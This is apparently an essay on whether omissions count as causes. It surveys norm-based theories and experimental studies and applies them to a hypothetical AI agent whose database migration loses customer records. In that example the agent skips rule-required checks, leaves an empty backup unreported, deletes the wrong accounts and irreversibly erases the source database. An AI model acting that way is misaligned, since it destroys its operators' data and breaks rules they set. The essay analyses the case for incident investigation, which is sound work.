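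"Normal" here means roughly what is supposed to happen. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood and rain to come in April. The standards vary from case to case, and what is supposed to happen is not always what usually happens. An unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time, and it is normal for tadpoles to become frogs although most get eaten first. But a habit can create a standard. If a man hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, then forgets and the plant dies, his forgetting is a cause of its death, even though he had no obligation to water it.

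McGrath arrives at this notion by rejecting narrower ones. Moral duty is too narrow because an alarm clock that fails to ring can make its owner late, and clocks have no duties. Reasonable expectation fails because it depends on the evidence people have. In her example, Larry is a habitual liar who promises to water plants because he likes to see them die. If he fabricates evidence that Iris, an innocent woman, will water a plant, it becomes reasonable to expect her to water it. Yet Larry's failure to water the plant is a cause of its death, and hers is not.

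Larry's case also shows that standards can conflict. Not watering is normal by the standard of his past behaviour but not by the standard of promising. McGrath requires only that one actual standard make the missing event a normal preventer, so Larry's promise is enough for his not watering to count as a cause.

McGrath's proposal competes with Lewis's view that "the Queen's not watering the flowers was a cause" is true but pointless to say. She objects that people don't just avoid such sentences, but assert and believe the opposite. Someone who denies that Caesar's birth was a cause of his death may change their mind after seeing the chain of events between the two. But telling people that the flowers would have lived if the Queen had watered them makes them doubt the but-for test instead of persuading them that she was a cause.

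McGrath amends the account so that an omission also counts as a cause of a later harm if the missing event would have been a normal way to prevent something that in turn caused the harm. Suppose a neglected plant dies, and then a bug that fed on it dies too. Watering houseplants is not a normal way to save bugs by any standard, but it is a normal way to keep the plant alive, so the failure to water is a cause of the bug's death. Similarly, reporting an empty backup is a normal way to prevent the loss of records. If that loss locks customers out a week later, the failure to report is a cause of the lockout as well.

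### Why let norms in?

A promise seems to be the wrong kind of thing to determine what causes what, so the proposal needs more support than the fact that it gives the right answers. Halpern and Hitchcock take up a reason that Christopher Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe offered in 2009. They argued that when people say what caused an outcome, they are typically identifying a suitable target for correction. The homeowner can find a more reliable neighbour, but she cannot do much about the watering habits of strangers. If causal judgements serve this purpose, it is no mistake for them to follow norms, since a departure from a norm is often the thing to correct.

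This suits someone investigating a failed run, who reads the log to find something to change. But sometimes the norms themselves need changing, because nobody wrote the rule that would have prevented the failure. The argument does not guarantee that judgements guided by existing norms will identify the missing rule.

### Ranking the alternatives

Halpern and Hitchcock turn the idea into a formal test without deciding which norms are right. They start from worlds, each of which assigns a value to every variable in the model. With the flower model's variables in the order (Hot, Watered, Dead), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). Some of the eight worlds break the equation Dead = Hot × (1 − Watered). In (0, 1, 1), for example, the weather is cool, the neighbour waters the flowers, and they die anyway.

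They then rank the worlds by normality. The expression s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. The symbol ≻ means strictly more normal, and ≡ means equally normal. Some pairs of worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. A world is more normal than another if some of its variables take more typical values and none take less typical ones. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are usually incomparable.

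The case of an assassin and a bodyguard shows why incomparable pairs are useful. The assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, the bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. The variables are related exactly as they are in the forest fire, where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. The repaired but-for test therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because he would have died if there had been poison and no antidote. Most people disagree. Compared with what happened, the world with poison and no antidote is more typical in lacking the antidote and less typical in containing the poison, so the two worlds are incomparable.

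The new test uses this ranking to limit which alternatives count. X is a cause of Y only if there is a permitted alternative, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a witness, in which X is different and Y does not happen. They add the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world. The antidote's only witness does not meet this requirement, so the antidote is not a cause. The ranking does not change the equation, which still implies that the Queen's watering would have saved the flowers.

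The ranking also grades causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and its grade is the normality of the most normal one. People should be most willing to call something "the cause" when its most normal witness ranks above those of its rivals.

The flower example involves only three worlds, each written as three values that show whether the weather is hot, whether the neighbour waters the flowers and whether the flowers die. The actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), where the weather is cool and the flowers live without watering. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), where the weather is hot but the neighbour waters the flowers and they live. The four positions that philosophers take on omissions correspond to four ways of ranking these two witnesses against the actual world.

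| View of omissions | Ranking | Heat | Not watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Always causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Equally good cause |
| Causes of a lesser kind (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Better cause | Weaker cause |
| Causes if they breach a norm (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) after a promise, (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) otherwise | Cause | Cause after a promise |

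In the top row, not acting is always more normal than acting, so the world in which the neighbour waters is less normal than the actual one and cannot be a witness. In the second row, her omission counts as a cause, but so does everyone else's.

The table assumes throughout that cool weather is more normal than hot weather. In a desert town, where heat is normal, the heat might not count as a cause. Similarly, Halpern and Hitchcock treat a lit match as the cause of a fire and the oxygen as background, because a world without oxygen is very abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen also counts as a cause.

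The rankings reproduce each philosopher's verdicts but not always the reasons. Beebee objects that an omission is not an event, and that objection would stand even if watering were completely normal.

### Two rules for the migration

Suppose the company that ordered the database migration had rules requiring agents to report failed backups and to compare row counts before erasing the source. Each of the five variables in the earlier equation for the loss has a witness that differs from the actual run only in that variable.

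| Change to the run | Compared with the actual run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not delete the wrong accounts | One mistake fewer, so more normal | Cause |
| The agent does not erase the old database | Keeps the comparison rule, so more normal | Cause |
| The agent reports the empty backup | Keeps the reporting rule, so more normal | Cause |
| The agent compares the row counts | Keeps the comparison rule, so more normal | Cause |
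| The agent asks about "inactive" | Does something no rule requires, so less normal | Not a cause |

The erasure passes because the second rule is conditional. An agent that leaves the old database alone has nothing to compare, so it breaks no rule as long as the company does not mind keeping the database for a while.

The test excludes the agent's failure to ask only if we assume that an agent normally carries on without asking when no rule tells it to ask. The test requires a witness at least as normal as the actual run, so a company that regarded asking and not asking as equally normal would also count the failure to ask as a cause, and would get three omissions from the same two rules.

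Removing the 34 missing questions leaves 42 of the agent's 76 single-step omissions. If the model keeps a separate variable for each step, all 42 remain, because a report at any step of its window would have satisfied the rule. But each rule only sets a deadline, the erasure at step 38, and the agent breaks each rule once. A modeller therefore has a reason to use one variable per rule, which reduces the 42 omissions to two.

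This also corrects the odd results of dividing responsibility. If the unasked question is held fixed as background, four items remain, and each gets a quarter of the loss under the Shapley value. The two commands that destroyed the data together get half, no matter how finely the log divides the steps. The supervising agent's 34 failures to halt the migration also drop out, unless a supervisor's job is to step in, in which case they count as a single omission, like an alarm clock's failure to ring.

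If the company adds a third rule, that agents must ask before acting on an ambiguous instruction, the agent's failure to ask becomes a cause too. The deadline for asking is the deletion at step 20, so the rule covers 16 of the 34 steps in the window when asking would save the records. An agent that asked at step 30 would save the records but still break the rule, so a report on the run should give both the window and the deadline.

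If doing nothing is always the default, then reporting, comparing and asking all count as less normal than what the agent did. Only the deletion and the erasure remain as causes, although the agent broke two rules. An agent could skip every check in its instructions, and none of those omissions would count as a cause. This default is therefore wrong for finding omissions, though it may have merits in metaphysics.

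The result with two rules is awkward for a different reason. It does not count the failure to ask as a cause, even though asking is the only one of the three missing actions that could also have prevented the wrong deletion. The best reply uses McGrath's broad notion of a standard. Competent database administrators ask before they act irreversibly on an unclear instruction, and if that practice applies to the agent, its failure to ask is a cause even though the company never wrote the rule down. Whether the practice applies depends on where an agent's norms come from, which a later section discusses.

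Her notion is so broad that, given enough standards, almost any missing event is normal by one of them. A security team might expect a second backup, a finance team an approval request, and an auditor both. One standard is enough for her test, so somebody still has to say which standards apply.

### Which of the remaining causes is the best one?

The deletion, the erasure and the two rule breaches are now on one list, and their grades should rank them. The general guideline gives little help. If the deletion is undone, the run still has an unreported backup, and if the backup is reported, the run still has a wrong deletion, so neither witness is more normal in every respect. The two can't be ranked until somebody decides which kind of fault is worse.

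The law often lets the causal grade of one person's conduct depend on how bad another's was. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They rank carelessness as the least abnormal fault, then negligence, then malice. If Bob is merely careless, the witness without Anne's negligence is more normal than the one without his carelessness, so her negligence is the better cause of the fire. If he throws the cigarette out of malice, his malice is the better cause, and Anne's negligence gets a lower grade although she did the same thing. Likewise, if the company regards concealing a failed backup as worse than skipping a comparison, the unmade report becomes the better explanation, and the grade of the skipped comparison falls although the omission itself is the same.

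Delay alone does not make something a weaker cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a nineteenth-century case in which a lit match ignited rum on a ship, the ship burned, the insurer lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. They count the insurer's loss as a better cause of his death than the match. For his death to depend on the loss, he only had to be unstable, but for it to depend on the match, there also had to be rum nearby, other flammable material and an insurance policy. Likewise, an omission at step 13 can be a strong cause of a harm that appears a week later, if little unusual has to happen in between.

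### Nearness instead of norms

Bernstein tries to select omissions while relying less on norms. She takes an omission to have three parts: an actual event, a possible event, and a similarity relation between them that the context determines. The technician's snack could have been a safety check, so his omission consists of the snack, the possible check and the relation between them. The possible event must also be near, meaning that few things about the world would have to change for it to happen. The technician knew how to do the check and was beside the plane. A check by Obama or Abraham Lincoln would have required larger changes, since Obama knew nothing about it and Lincoln was dead.

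Bernstein calls near omissions causally salient, but she does not claim that they are causes, and she reserves causation for actual events. Her account also has no sharp cut-off for nearness. An aviation hobbyist who is standing near the plane and knows the procedure is nearer than Obama and further than the technician, and it is unclear on her account whether his failure is near enough to count.

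In the migration, this test includes the unasked question, which the two rules left out, because the agent had read the instruction and could send messages. But if the agent never noticed that "inactive" had two meanings, it is in the position of her bystander who cannot save a choking man because he does not know the Heimlich manoeuvre. The agent did have the information it needed to notice the empty backup, since the zero file size was in the output.

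But the nearness test barely shortens the list, because almost everything an agent could do with its tools is near. The agents could have asked, reported or compared at every step of the windows for doing so, and the supervisor could likewise have halted the run. The test rules out the omissions of Obama and the Queen but leaves most of the 110 omissions that the previous section counted for the two agents.

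Bernstein has an answer to Beebee's worry that a thoroughly negligent dog owner would escape. She looks at what the person could do in the moment, and does not count a bad disposition as an obstacle. By this standard, an agent that never asks in a hundred restarts is as able to ask as one that asks in thirty of them. Where there is no urgency, she also considers an earlier omission, so a drug company that habitually skips trials is responsible for having failed to change the habit. For an agent, the people able to change the habit are presumably those who train and deploy it.

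McGrath's examples are harder to answer. Alice goes on holiday and forgets to ask her reliable neighbour Andrew to water her plant. In the nearest situation in which the plant survives, she remembers and Andrew waters it. Yet only Alice's failure to arrange the watering seems to be a cause of the plant's death, not Andrew's failure to water it. Bernstein could reply that Andrew did not know about the plant, but a phone call telling him is not a distant possibility.

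She considers two neighbours who both pass the wilting plant, only one of whom has promised to water it. She concedes that the two possible waterings are equally near and that the promise helps settle who is responsible. Nearness is therefore useful for excluding actions that an agent could not have taken, but choosing among the actions it could have taken still requires norms.

### Links that work as designed

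Vaassen (2022) argues in *Absence and Abnormality* that defining causes by norms excludes some absences that clearly are causes. In a single-action revolver, the shooter first cocks the hammer, which coils a spring, and a part called the sear holds the hammer back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the hammer strikes. The gun fires because the sear is not blocking the hammer, so an absence is among the causes. This absence is normal, since the sear is supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. The claim that only abnormal absences are causes is therefore false.

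People often attribute that claim to McGrath, but Vaassen shows that McGrath's proposal is different and survives the example. In the nearest normal situations in which the gun does not fire, nobody has pulled the trigger and the sear is holding the hammer. The sear is thus a normal preventer of the shot, although its absence was also normal. Halpern and Hitchcock's test seems to survive in the same way, because it permits a witness in which the hammer is cocked and nobody touches the trigger, which is ordinary for a revolver.

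A safeguard for agents can work like this sear. Suppose a lock prevents the agent from erasing the old database until the backup tool reports success. In the migration, the tool reports success for an empty file, and the lock opens as designed. An investigator who looked only for abnormal absences would miss the open lock, though it is one of the things the company most needs to change. McGrath's proposal counts the open lock as a cause, because a lock that blocks an erasure after a failed backup is a normal preventer of data loss.

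Vaassen's other revolver is double-action, so one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear can prevent the shot only by malfunctioning, so it is not a normal preventer, yet its release of the hammer is as much a part of the mechanism as before. This case does count against McGrath's account. It also seems to count against the ranking of worlds, because every witness involves either a jammed sear or a hammer that cocked itself.

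Vaassen leaves two replies open. The theory might need refinement, or surveys might show that people do not regard such absences as causes, and then the only remaining worry would be that some causal chains have gaps. The second reply is good enough for analysing failed runs, because the equations still contain every link and a list of things to correct need not include a part that could only have prevented the harm by breaking.

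### Could better variables do the same work?

Philosophers disagree about whether causal models need defaults. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that the standard models fail because they do not distinguish a system's default state from departures from it. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes a list of default values in the causal model. On the other side, Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the arguments that Halpern and others give for adding a normality ordering.

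Defenders of defaults most need to answer Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017). One of its objections, the "adjust-the-model" argument, threatens a main motivation for the ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock say that people can agree on every equation and still disagree about causes, so something other than the equations must differ between them. According to Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, this seems vulnerable to a version of the objection if it is meant to describe how people actually reason, because people who disagree may be using different models.

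Halpern and Hitchcock themselves note that the bodyguard's antidote stops being a cause of survival if the model gains a variable for whether any poison was actually neutralised. This solution needs no normality ranking, and they say it may be the better one.

The same repair does not work for the migration. The antidote case was missing a stage in the process, but no such stage separates a required report from an optional question. Either would have prevented the loss by ordinary means. The modeller could instead leave Q, the variable for asking, out of the equation, as one leaves out the Queen. But the reason would be that nobody required or expected the agent to ask, so the norm would enter through the choice of variables.

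Defenders of Blanchard and Schaffer's view could accept this and say that norms need to enter only once, so the ranking is superfluous. That may be true for the verdict on a single run, but the ranking has a practical advantage for a company that examines many runs, because the unasked question, Q, stays in the equation. Someone who thinks the agent should have asked can change the ranking and see what follows, which they could not do in a model without Q.

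### The neighbour nobody relied on

Suppose the neighbour promised to water the flowers, but everyone knows she never keeps such promises. Her failure is then statistically normal. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether this makes her less of a cause, and whether people could therefore escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. Their hunch is that she may be just as blameworthy, but people might be less inclined to call her a cause because they would give part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

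McGrath gives a firmer answer in the case of Larry, whose watering counts as a normal preventer whatever his record, because the standard comes from promising. Likewise, if an agent has skipped the row count in every previous migration, the next skipped count is still a cause as long as the rule requiring it is in force.

Both answers can be right about the same run. The agent's failure to compare is a cause by the company's rule, and the company's decision to use an agent with that record is a cause by ordinary standards of care. Having both answers is more useful to an investigator than having either alone, but it requires the ranking to keep prescriptive and statistical norms separate. If the company sets its defaults by what its agents usually do, a failure that becomes common enough stops appearing in its reports. The next section covers experiments on which kind of norm people follow.

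### Does causation become subjective?

Suppose two companies' agents produce identical runs that end in the same loss, but only one company has a rule about comparing row counts. On the normative approach, the skipped comparison is a cause of the loss at that company and may not be at the other. Many philosophers find this unacceptable because they think causation should be a fact about what happened on the servers. The approach is also suspicious because it lets a company shorten the list of its agent's failures by deleting its rules.

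Halpern and Hitchcock reply that objectivity lies in the equations, which are the same for both companies, since a comparison would have saved the records in either. Actual causation does vary between the companies. By this they mean the judgement, after the event, of what was responsible for an outcome, which they regard as a rather specialised notion even though ordinary language expresses it with the plain verb "cause". They also deny that the choice of norms is arbitrary, because a lawyer who says that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the defaults she assumes, and her opponent can attack them.

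McGrath replies differently, by denying that norms always depend on human opinion. Rain in April would be normal even if nobody were there to expect it. This reply helps with hearts and weather but less with software agents, because most of the standards for their work come from the people who use them. A better reply to the example of the company that deletes its rules is that her test includes standards the company does not control, such as the ordinary practice of people who run databases.

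She also says that little may depend on the dispute. Even if the normal proposal is wrong about causation by omission, it may still describe when people are willing to say that an omission caused something. An investigator can work with either reading, as long as the report on a failed run separates whether a comparison would have saved the records from whether the agent should have made it. The equation represents the first, which can be tested by running the agent again. The second depends on the rules in force at the time, which the report has to name.

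## Do people and language models judge omissions by norms?

Beebee and McGrath both rely on what people would say if asked. Beebee expects most people to deny that a missing cow caused the orchids' death, and McGrath treats such denials as evidence that causation by omission depends on norms. Researchers have since asked people questions like these. In one of the first of these studies, in 2007, the philosophers Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery looked for evidence that people count omissions as causes at all, and found none.

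A later study by Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues described a crash at a crossroads. Greta had a green light, Rachel had a red one, and neither braked. People were more willing to say that Rachel's not braking was a cause. This shows that norms affect people's answers, but participants might have denied that either omission was a cause, only less firmly for Rachel's. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, designed their experiments to distinguish calling an omission a cause from denying it less firmly.

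### Silent teammates and unoiled machines

Their first experiment used an invented sport called Bash Ball, in which players called Bashers stand still and throw balls at the other team's Runners. Zach, a Basher, does not tell his team's Runner, Harmon, where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit and has to leave the game. The rules let Bashers talk to their Runners in one version and forbid it in the other. Of the 29 people who read the first version, 21 agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to get out, compared with 7 of the 29 who read the second. A warning would have saved Harmon in both versions, so the but-for test cannot explain the difference.

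Nobody forbids the Queen or the postman to water the flowers, so their position differs from Zach's in the second version. The next experiment is closer to the philosophers' examples. A machine breaks down because nobody oiled it, and oiling it was Janet's job. When Kate had no duty to the machine, 21% of the 28 participants said that her failure to oil it caused the breakdown. When she was Janet's backup, 92% of 37 said so. Almost everyone counted Janet's omission as a cause in both versions (96% and 95%).

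Participants were no less likely to count Janet's omission as a cause when Kate's was added, so they were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, as the Shapley value does. If people judge agents in the same way, they would count both of the migration agent's breaches, the unreported backup and the skipped comparison, as causes, and neither would make the other seem less of a cause. However, about a fifth of participants counted Kate's omission as a cause even when she had no duty to act. McGrath's account describes the majority, but a minority seems to apply something closer to the but-for test.

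People answering a survey may guess what the researcher wants to hear, so Henne and colleagues also ran a memory test. Participants read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later had to fill in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, and so breached a norm by not oiling the machine, 51 of 72 wrongly remembered "caused" or a related form. When she was not the backup, 31 of 64 did. The test didn't ask for opinions about causes, so the result is harder to explain as participants trying to please the researcher. But the difference was smaller than in the survey, and nearly half of the second group made the mistake even though Kate had breached no norm.

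The last experiment tested Beebee's view that people who call an omission a cause are confusing causing with explaining. The researchers asked some of 148 economics students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and others whether the machine broke down "because" she did not oil it. The average answers were 10.73 and 10.63 on a scale from 1 to 14. Students who did well on a short test of reflective thinking answered much like the rest. Henne and colleagues take this as some evidence against Beebee, since reflective people should be less confused, though they admit they are drawing an inference from finding no difference. I think the evidence is even weaker than that, because if students confused the two questions, the two groups would give similar answers, as they did.

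### The professor and the pens

Much of the evidence that norms affect causal judgement concerns actions. In the best-known experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants rated claims about who caused the problem on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). Halpern and Hitchcock report an average rating of 2.2 for the claim that the professor caused it and −1.2 for the claim that the assistant did.

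When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 and 2.51. The original scores convert to 6.2 and 2.8 on that scale, so the gap shrank from 3.4 points to about 1.5. The professor still scored higher, but his new score was almost exactly the midpoint, so people on average neither agreed nor disagreed that he caused the problem.

Another version let everyone take pens. The professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes against each other, and they conclude that people also judge causes partly by comparing them. The oil experiment showed no such trade-off between Janet and Kate. Perhaps omissions differ from actions here, or perhaps Janet's share was so obvious that nothing could lower it.

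### When people see the alternatives

Henne later came to doubt that norms affect these judgements directly. *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne, 2019) considers another explanation, that a norm draws attention to some of the things that could have happened and away from others. If so, the norm should matter less when people are already considering all the relevant possibilities.

Henne showed 852 people pictures of a machine that plays music while a blue wire is not touching a battery. A safety switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery. One group saw only a picture of the wire not touching the battery and music playing. A second group also saw the wire touching the battery and no music playing. A third group saw both pictures and another in which the wire was not touching the battery and there was still no music. Everyone then chose whether the wire's not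 touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music.

With one picture, people chose "causes" more often if the wire was supposed to be touching. The norm still had an effect with two pictures, but Henne found none with three. In two further experiments, with 557 and 533 people, he also told participants which combinations were impossible. The norm again made no detectable difference, and people chose the verb that suited the possibilities they had seen.

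These results limit the earlier ones less than they seem to. Even with one picture, the norm had a small effect, 0.12 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, and an experiment with a few hundred people can easily miss a slightly smaller one. In the later experiments, the effect was 0.08 and 0.07 for participants who saw the "allows" possibilities. Participants were also choosing between two verbs, and someone who says that an omission allowed a harm may still think it was one of the causes. The experiments compared the same omission under two norms and never asked participants to choose between the neighbour and the Queen, so they don't directly test Henne's suggestion that considering possibilities solves the problem of profligate causes.

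These findings suggest that readers of an incident report may judge by the rule if they learn only that the agent skipped a required check. If the report also describes what would have happened with and without the check, they may pay more attention to that.

*Marbles in inaction* (Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, 2017) builds this second kind of information into a model of causal judgement. When a team concedes a goal, the model addresses whether the ball would have gone in anyway, but not why people blame a defender rather than the goalkeeper for failing to stop it. It extends an earlier model in which people judge causes by simulating what would otherwise have happened. An omission counts as a cause to the extent that the outcome would have been different if the omitted action had been taken. Two experiments show that people's understanding of the situation affects their verdict by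 changing which alternatives they consider.

Unlike rules, this makes causation in the migration a matter of degree. If the administrator reads only one in ten of her messages, not asking her is a weak cause of the loss, whether or not a rule required asking. Skipping the comparison is a stronger cause because the comparison did not depend on anyone's reply.

### Do actions count for more?

The migration agent deleted accounts and also failed to ask a question. If people see actions as more causal than inactions, they will tend to name the deletion as the cause, even when both break a rule.

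Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, used everyday stories to compare how people judge actions and inactions as causes. In one, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. He either moves the motor into that position or finds it already there and leaves it. Each of the 806 participants read one of three stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the outcome happened because of what the person did or did not do. Across the three stories, the average rating was 6.25 for actions and 5.75 for inactions.

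Another 806 people read versions of the same stories with a second sufficient condition. For example, the boat starts if the motor is in the lock position or if the gear is in neutral, and the gear is already in neutral. The order reversed, and inactions averaged 4.11 across the stories while actions averaged 2.72. A third experiment, with 1,695 people and new stories, compared the two arrangements directly.

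| Arrangement | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| Either condition enough | 3.26 | 4.50 |

The reversal is evidence against the explanation that people see actions as passing on a physical force and inactions as passing on nothing. That explanation predicts a lower score for inaction in both rows. The researchers instead start from the observation that people find it easier to imagine an action not happening than to imagine someone who did nothing acting instead.

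A model by Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe turns this into a formula. Let C be the factor being judged, whether an action or an inaction, and let A be the other condition. Let p be how readily people imagine C staying as it was, and q the same for A. The strength of C as a cause is

strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Necessity is the degree to which the outcome would disappear without C. Sufficiency is the degree to which C would bring it about if other things varied. When both conditions are needed, the outcome always disappears without C, so necessity is 1. C produces the outcome only if A holds, so sufficiency is q, and the strength is 1 − p(1 − q). When either condition is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p.

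Suppose p is 0.3 for an action and 0.8 for an inaction, and q is 0.5. When both conditions are needed, the action scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the inaction scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When either is enough, the action scores 0.3 and the inaction scores 0.8. The numbers are invented, but the order of the scores matches the table.

In the migration, the loss needed both the deletion and the missing question. The formula gives C a lower score when the other condition, A, is an action, because q is then low. With p = 0.8, the unasked question scores 0.84 beside another inaction (q = 0.8) but only 0.44 beside a deletion (q = 0.3). So a dramatic command in the log would make the missing question look less important, even though asking would still have saved the records. Henne reports finding this pattern in three stories. In one, a customer gets a free coffee sample because they have bought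 beans before and are on a mailing list.

These results may not apply to omissions such as skipping a check, because leaving a motor where it is breaks no rule and harms nobody. People also regarded inactions as causes, rating them above 5.5 out of 7 when both conditions were needed. The formula fits the ratings, but the thinking supposed to lie behind it remains unconfirmed. When the researchers asked people directly how relevant the alternatives seemed, a repeat of the test found no difference between actions and inactions.

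### Unequal rules

People make a similar distinction in moral judgement. In a story from a 1991 study by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, John knows that his tennis opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when his opponent orders it. People tend to judge the recommendation as worse. *Omission bias* reports a pre-registered replication, with 313 participants, of an experiment from the same study. Participants again rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through omission.

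Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue in *Is there really an omission effect?* that such comparisons are unfair because the action and the omission usually break different rules. John's recommendation, for example, breaks a rule against making people ill, while his silence breaks at most a duty to warn. When Willemsen and Reuter made the rules equivalent, the difference disappeared, even when the person foresaw and intended the harm. This does not explain the causal effect, because their result concerns moral judgement and the motorboat stories involve no broken rule. But it suggests checking whether the rules are equally strict before comparing an agent's deletion with its failure to ask. If the company has a strict rule about deleting and only a vague expectation about asking, a harsher verdict on the deletion may reflect the rules alone.

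### What the answers are evidence for

All of this concerns how people select causes, and they could be selecting them wrongly. Lewis set selection aside because he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes before anyone singles one out. Bernstein makes a similar complaint about experiments on norms. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard reply that ordinary use partly determines what the word "causation" refers to, and that ordinary use depends heavily on norms. That is a reasonable view about the word, but it will not persuade someone who thinks ordinary use contains a mistake.

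Psychologists also disagree about why norms have this effect. One proposal is that people want to blame somebody and adjust their causal judgement to fit that wish. *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* (Kirfel and Phillips, 2022) repeats and extends twelve studies of norm violations, which also affect whether people see an action as free or intentional. It describes a continuing dispute between researchers who stress the action that broke the norm and others who stress what the person had in mind. The second view would matter for agents because it is unclear what, if anything, a language model has in mind when it skips a check.

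Most people excused Zach's silence in the Bash Ball case when the rules required it. Someone investigating a failed run who judged the same way could overlook the rule itself, and a rule that stops teammates from warning each other may be what the team should change.

### Language models as judges

Language models now read many of these runs, and they may lean towards inaction for different reasons than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that several models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also inclined to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. A comparison of models before and after chatbot training suggested that this training was the likely source. The models date from 2024, and newer ones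 may behave differently.

Cheung and colleagues asked what someone should do. They did not ask what caused a harm, or measure whether a preference for inaction changes which part of a failed run a model names. A model with this preference might excuse an agent for not asking, or treat a deletion as especially blameworthy, and either would make it more likely to name commissions. But a model could also advise inaction and still recognise a missing check when it reads a log. Feng and colleagues found that the best untrained model identified about half of the missing actions, but this does not settle whether the preference has an effect. A model can miss an omission because it never noticed that the action was due, or because it noticed and decided that the action was not important.

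To tell these apart, an experimenter could write two versions of the migration that end in the same loss. In one, the agent runs the deletion. In the other, a scheduled job will delete the accounts unless the agent cancels it, and the agent lets it run. The company's rules would be equally strict about both. If a model names the agent's behaviour as the cause more often in the first version, it is favouring commissions. Adding or removing a rule about asking would show whether the model's judgments follow norms as people's do. The stories should be new, because the published ones may be in the models' training data, and a model could repeat the known answer instead of judging the case.

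The habit of answering "no" is easier to check. A model with this habit would tend to answer "no" both to "Did the agent's failure to ask cause the loss?" and to "Would the records have been lost even if the agent had asked?" The first answer means that the omission was not a cause, while the second suggests that it was. An engineer who uses a model to read failed runs can ask it both questions and set aside the runs where the answers conflict.

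## What should count as the default for an agent?

An investigator can use a normality ordering to work out which omissions are causes, but somebody first has to decide what is normal. For an agent, that means choosing a default to compare the actual run with. The default can be a way of behaving, such as doing nothing or following the company's rules, or a result, such as every customer still being able to log in. This choice determines which of the migration agent's three omissions count against it.

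### Five candidates

Doing nothing is the simplest default, but it excludes all three omissions as causes and leaves only the deletion and the erasure, as shown in the section on norms.

Another possible default is the agent's own past behaviour. Suppose that in a hundred earlier runs it asked about unclear instructions 30 times, reported suspicious backups 20 times and compared row counts 90 times. Then only its failure to compare row counts is unusual. An engineer who wants to know why this run went wrong when most did not would start with that omission. But this default excuses any fault that becomes common, and it makes the verdict on an identical run depend on which version of the model the company uses.

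A third default is what the agent's instructions and rules require. Under the company's two rules, only the unasked question drops out.

A competent database administrator would probably have done all three things. Asking the question is the least certain of them, because someone who had worked at the company for ten years might already know that "inactive" always meant closed there. The agent didn't know this, so the fair comparison is with a competent contractor on their first day.

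Finally, the default can be an outcome, for example that every customer with an open account can log in after the migration. The actual outcome was worse, and each of the three missing actions would have prevented it.

| Default | Not asking | Not reporting | Not comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Not a departure | Not a departure | Not a departure |
| The agent's usual behaviour | Not a departure | Not a departure | Departure |
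| Its instructions and rules | Not a departure | Departure | Departure |
| A competent professional | Departure | Departure | Departure |
| A default outcome | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The last two rows give the same result for the agent but not for anyone else. Under the professional default, a stranger who failed to halt the migration did nothing unusual. Under the outcome default, the stranger's failure also counts as a cause, since halting the migration would have saved the records.

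### Why reinforcement-learning research started from inaction

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for results. If the reward covers only reaching the far side of a room, the program may walk through a vase on the way. Designers cannot list in advance everything it should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on disturbing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each time step t:

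r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

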